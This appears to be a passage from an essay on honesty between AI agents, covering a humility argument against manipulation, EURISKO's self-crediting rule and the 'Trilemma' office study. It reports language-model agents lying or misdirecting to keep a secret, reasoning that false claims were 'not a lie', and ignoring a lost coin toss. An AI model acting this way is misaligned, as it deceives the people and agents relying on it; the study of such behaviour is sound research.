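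Two agents can end up agreeing on something false if they accept each other's claims as a favour. Suppose two robots inspect 100 corridors, all of them clear. One has a faulty camera that shows spills in 20 of them, and the other has a different fault and sees crates in 20. If each accepts the other's reports to stay on good terms, they will agree on 20 spills and 20 sets of crates. Compromise is a sensible way to share a charger, but it doesn't help the robots find out what is in a corridor, so they would do better to keep disagreeing and send someone to look.

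One can object that honest reporting is itself a form of cooperation when interests conflict. A robot that tells a rival the charger is free gives up an advantage, and may reasonably expect honest reports in return. But it can't reasonably expect the rival to believe its reports in return, because the rival has to judge each one on the evidence. Returning favours and believing reports are harder to separate when a robot reports on its own future conduct. Whether it will yield tomorrow may depend on how its partner treats it today, so past favours are part of the evidence about what it will do.

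### Honesty as a guard against one's own mistakes

The arguments so far assume that the speaker knows the facts, whereas *The humility argument for honesty* starts from the possibility that the speaker is wrong. People often defend honesty as a way to earn others' trust, and the essay argues that it is also a way of trusting others to use information well.

Its author once had a sore neck, and the only explanation he could find online was cancer. He could have described his symptoms in a way that ensured his doctor diagnosed it. But the soreness came from exercise he had recently taken up, and cancer treatment would have harmed him. If he had reported only the symptoms that fit cancer, the doctor would have lacked the information needed to correct him.

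The same applies to persuasion that works equally well whether or not the speaker is right. Even without lies, it prevents the listener from combining the speaker's information with its own.

Suppose a robot's advice about routes is right 80 per cent of the time. If it gives its reasons honestly, the listener uses its own knowledge to catch three quarters of the mistakes, but also rejects 5 per cent of the good advice. The pair then makes the right choice in

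(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.75) = 91%

of cases. If the adviser uses tactics that always succeed, the pair is right only as often as the adviser, which is 80 per cent of the time.

The result depends on how often the adviser is right. If it is right 99 per cent of the time and nothing else changes, honest advice leads to the right choice in about 95 per cent of cases, while irresistible persuasion does so in 99 per cent. The case for honesty is also weaker when the listener is easily confused, and in the debate experiments many language models gave up correct answers. However, an adviser has to estimate its own reliability before it can justify manipulation on these grounds. One that believes it is right 99 per cent of the time, but is really right 80 per cent, makes matters worse by manipulating its partner and loses the corrections that might have revealed its overconfidence.

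The essay adds that if manipulation works, others are probably already using it, so the speaker's own information may be unreliable. It gives an example from EURISKO, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that invented its own rules of thumb and gave credit to those that contributed to good answers. One rule kept rising in value without doing useful work, because it searched for successful ideas and added its own name to the list of contributors.

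The humility argument is strongest for an agent that wants its partner to choose well. It gives a robot much less reason to be honest if that robot wants the charger for itself and knows that its rival needs it more.

### When honesty conflicts with a secret

An agent's duty to be honest may also conflict with a duty not to reveal the truth. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) tested this conflict in a simulated office where personal agents assigned work on behalf of four employees.

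Two data scientists, Alice and Carol, had to take one task each, and the first task meant working with Bob. Private messages showed that both women wanted to avoid him because he had harassed colleagues, and neither knew the other felt the same way. Both were much better prepared for the task with Bob than for the other. The agents had instructions to handle the staffing without asking for approval and not to reveal private information. A fourth employee's agent chaired the discussion and pressed anyone who refused a task to give the real reason.

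An agent that wanted to keep its employee away from Bob had several options:

- It could give a false or misleading reason, which kept the secret but was dishonest.
- It could reveal the real reason, which was honest but broke the confidence.
- It could refuse to explain, which was honest and kept the secret but might leave the work unassigned.
- It could give in and accept the task with Bob, which was also honest and discreet but failed its employee.

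Taraz and colleagues ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models, which gave them 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol, none of which had been told to lie. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Forty-one of them made false claims, usually about their employee's suitability for the other task or her schedule. Another 66 misdirected the others by presenting a true consideration as if it were the real reason. The remaining 28 did not deceive anyone, mostly because they declined to explain.

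Deception rarely worked. Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed, and in each of those only one of the two agents got its employee away from Bob. At least 91 of the 107 deceptive agents therefore failed. In most runs both agents kept claiming the same task until time ran out. Some groups proposed tossing a coin, but the agents usually refused. In one of the two runs with a coin toss, the loser kept its claim anyway.

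The researchers also varied the instruction about confidentiality. The table shows percentages of all 140 agents at each level.

| Confidentiality instruction | Revealed the wish to avoid Bob | Made a false claim | Misdirected without a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% |
| General | 29% | 29% | 47% |
| Strong and specific | 1% | 28% | 41% |

Stricter instructions protected the secret almost completely, but some of that protection relied on dishonesty. Some agents count in more than one column because they revealed the secret and also gave misleading reasons.

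Adding a sentence that told the agents never to lie did not help. In a test with five of the models under the strong confidentiality instruction, roughly 30 of 100 agents made false claims with or without the added sentence. Of the 41 agents that made false claims in the main experiment, 20 had recognized in their written reasoning that the claim was false. In 18 of those cases the agent then argued itself out of that doubt, sometimes concluding that the claim was "not a lie", which limits how much a rule against lying can help.

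A convenient excuse could lead a model to deceive more often. In another version of the test, a colleague asked Alice for help at four o'clock, the only time Bob could meet. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of two closed models in the main test, had made no deceptive statement in 11 of 20 cases in that test, but in this version it presented the four o'clock commitment as fixed in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, agents usually asked the colleague to move the appointment. The excuse test used the stricter confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the change.

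All these numbers come from one scenario, which the researchers designed to make every option unattractive, so they don't measure how often agents lie at work. The researchers also told the agents not to hand the decision to someone else. An office could instead let an agent say that it had a confidential objection and leave the decision to a manager who knew the reason. Agents would still have to refuse routinely to explain their objections, even when they had nothing to hide, because otherwise a refusal would give the secret away.

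In 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* described deception and manipulation between AI agents as under-explored, along with the advantages several agents might have over one in deceiving others. *Trilemma* addresses the first topic. It was not designed to measure the second, but it provides some evidence on whether agents with a common secret support each other. In some versions, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they wanted to avoid Bob. In 105 runs, Alice's agent read those messages and then wrote to Carol's agent. It made some cooperative gesture in 74 of those runs, but in 26 it made none and urged Carol to take the task with Bob.
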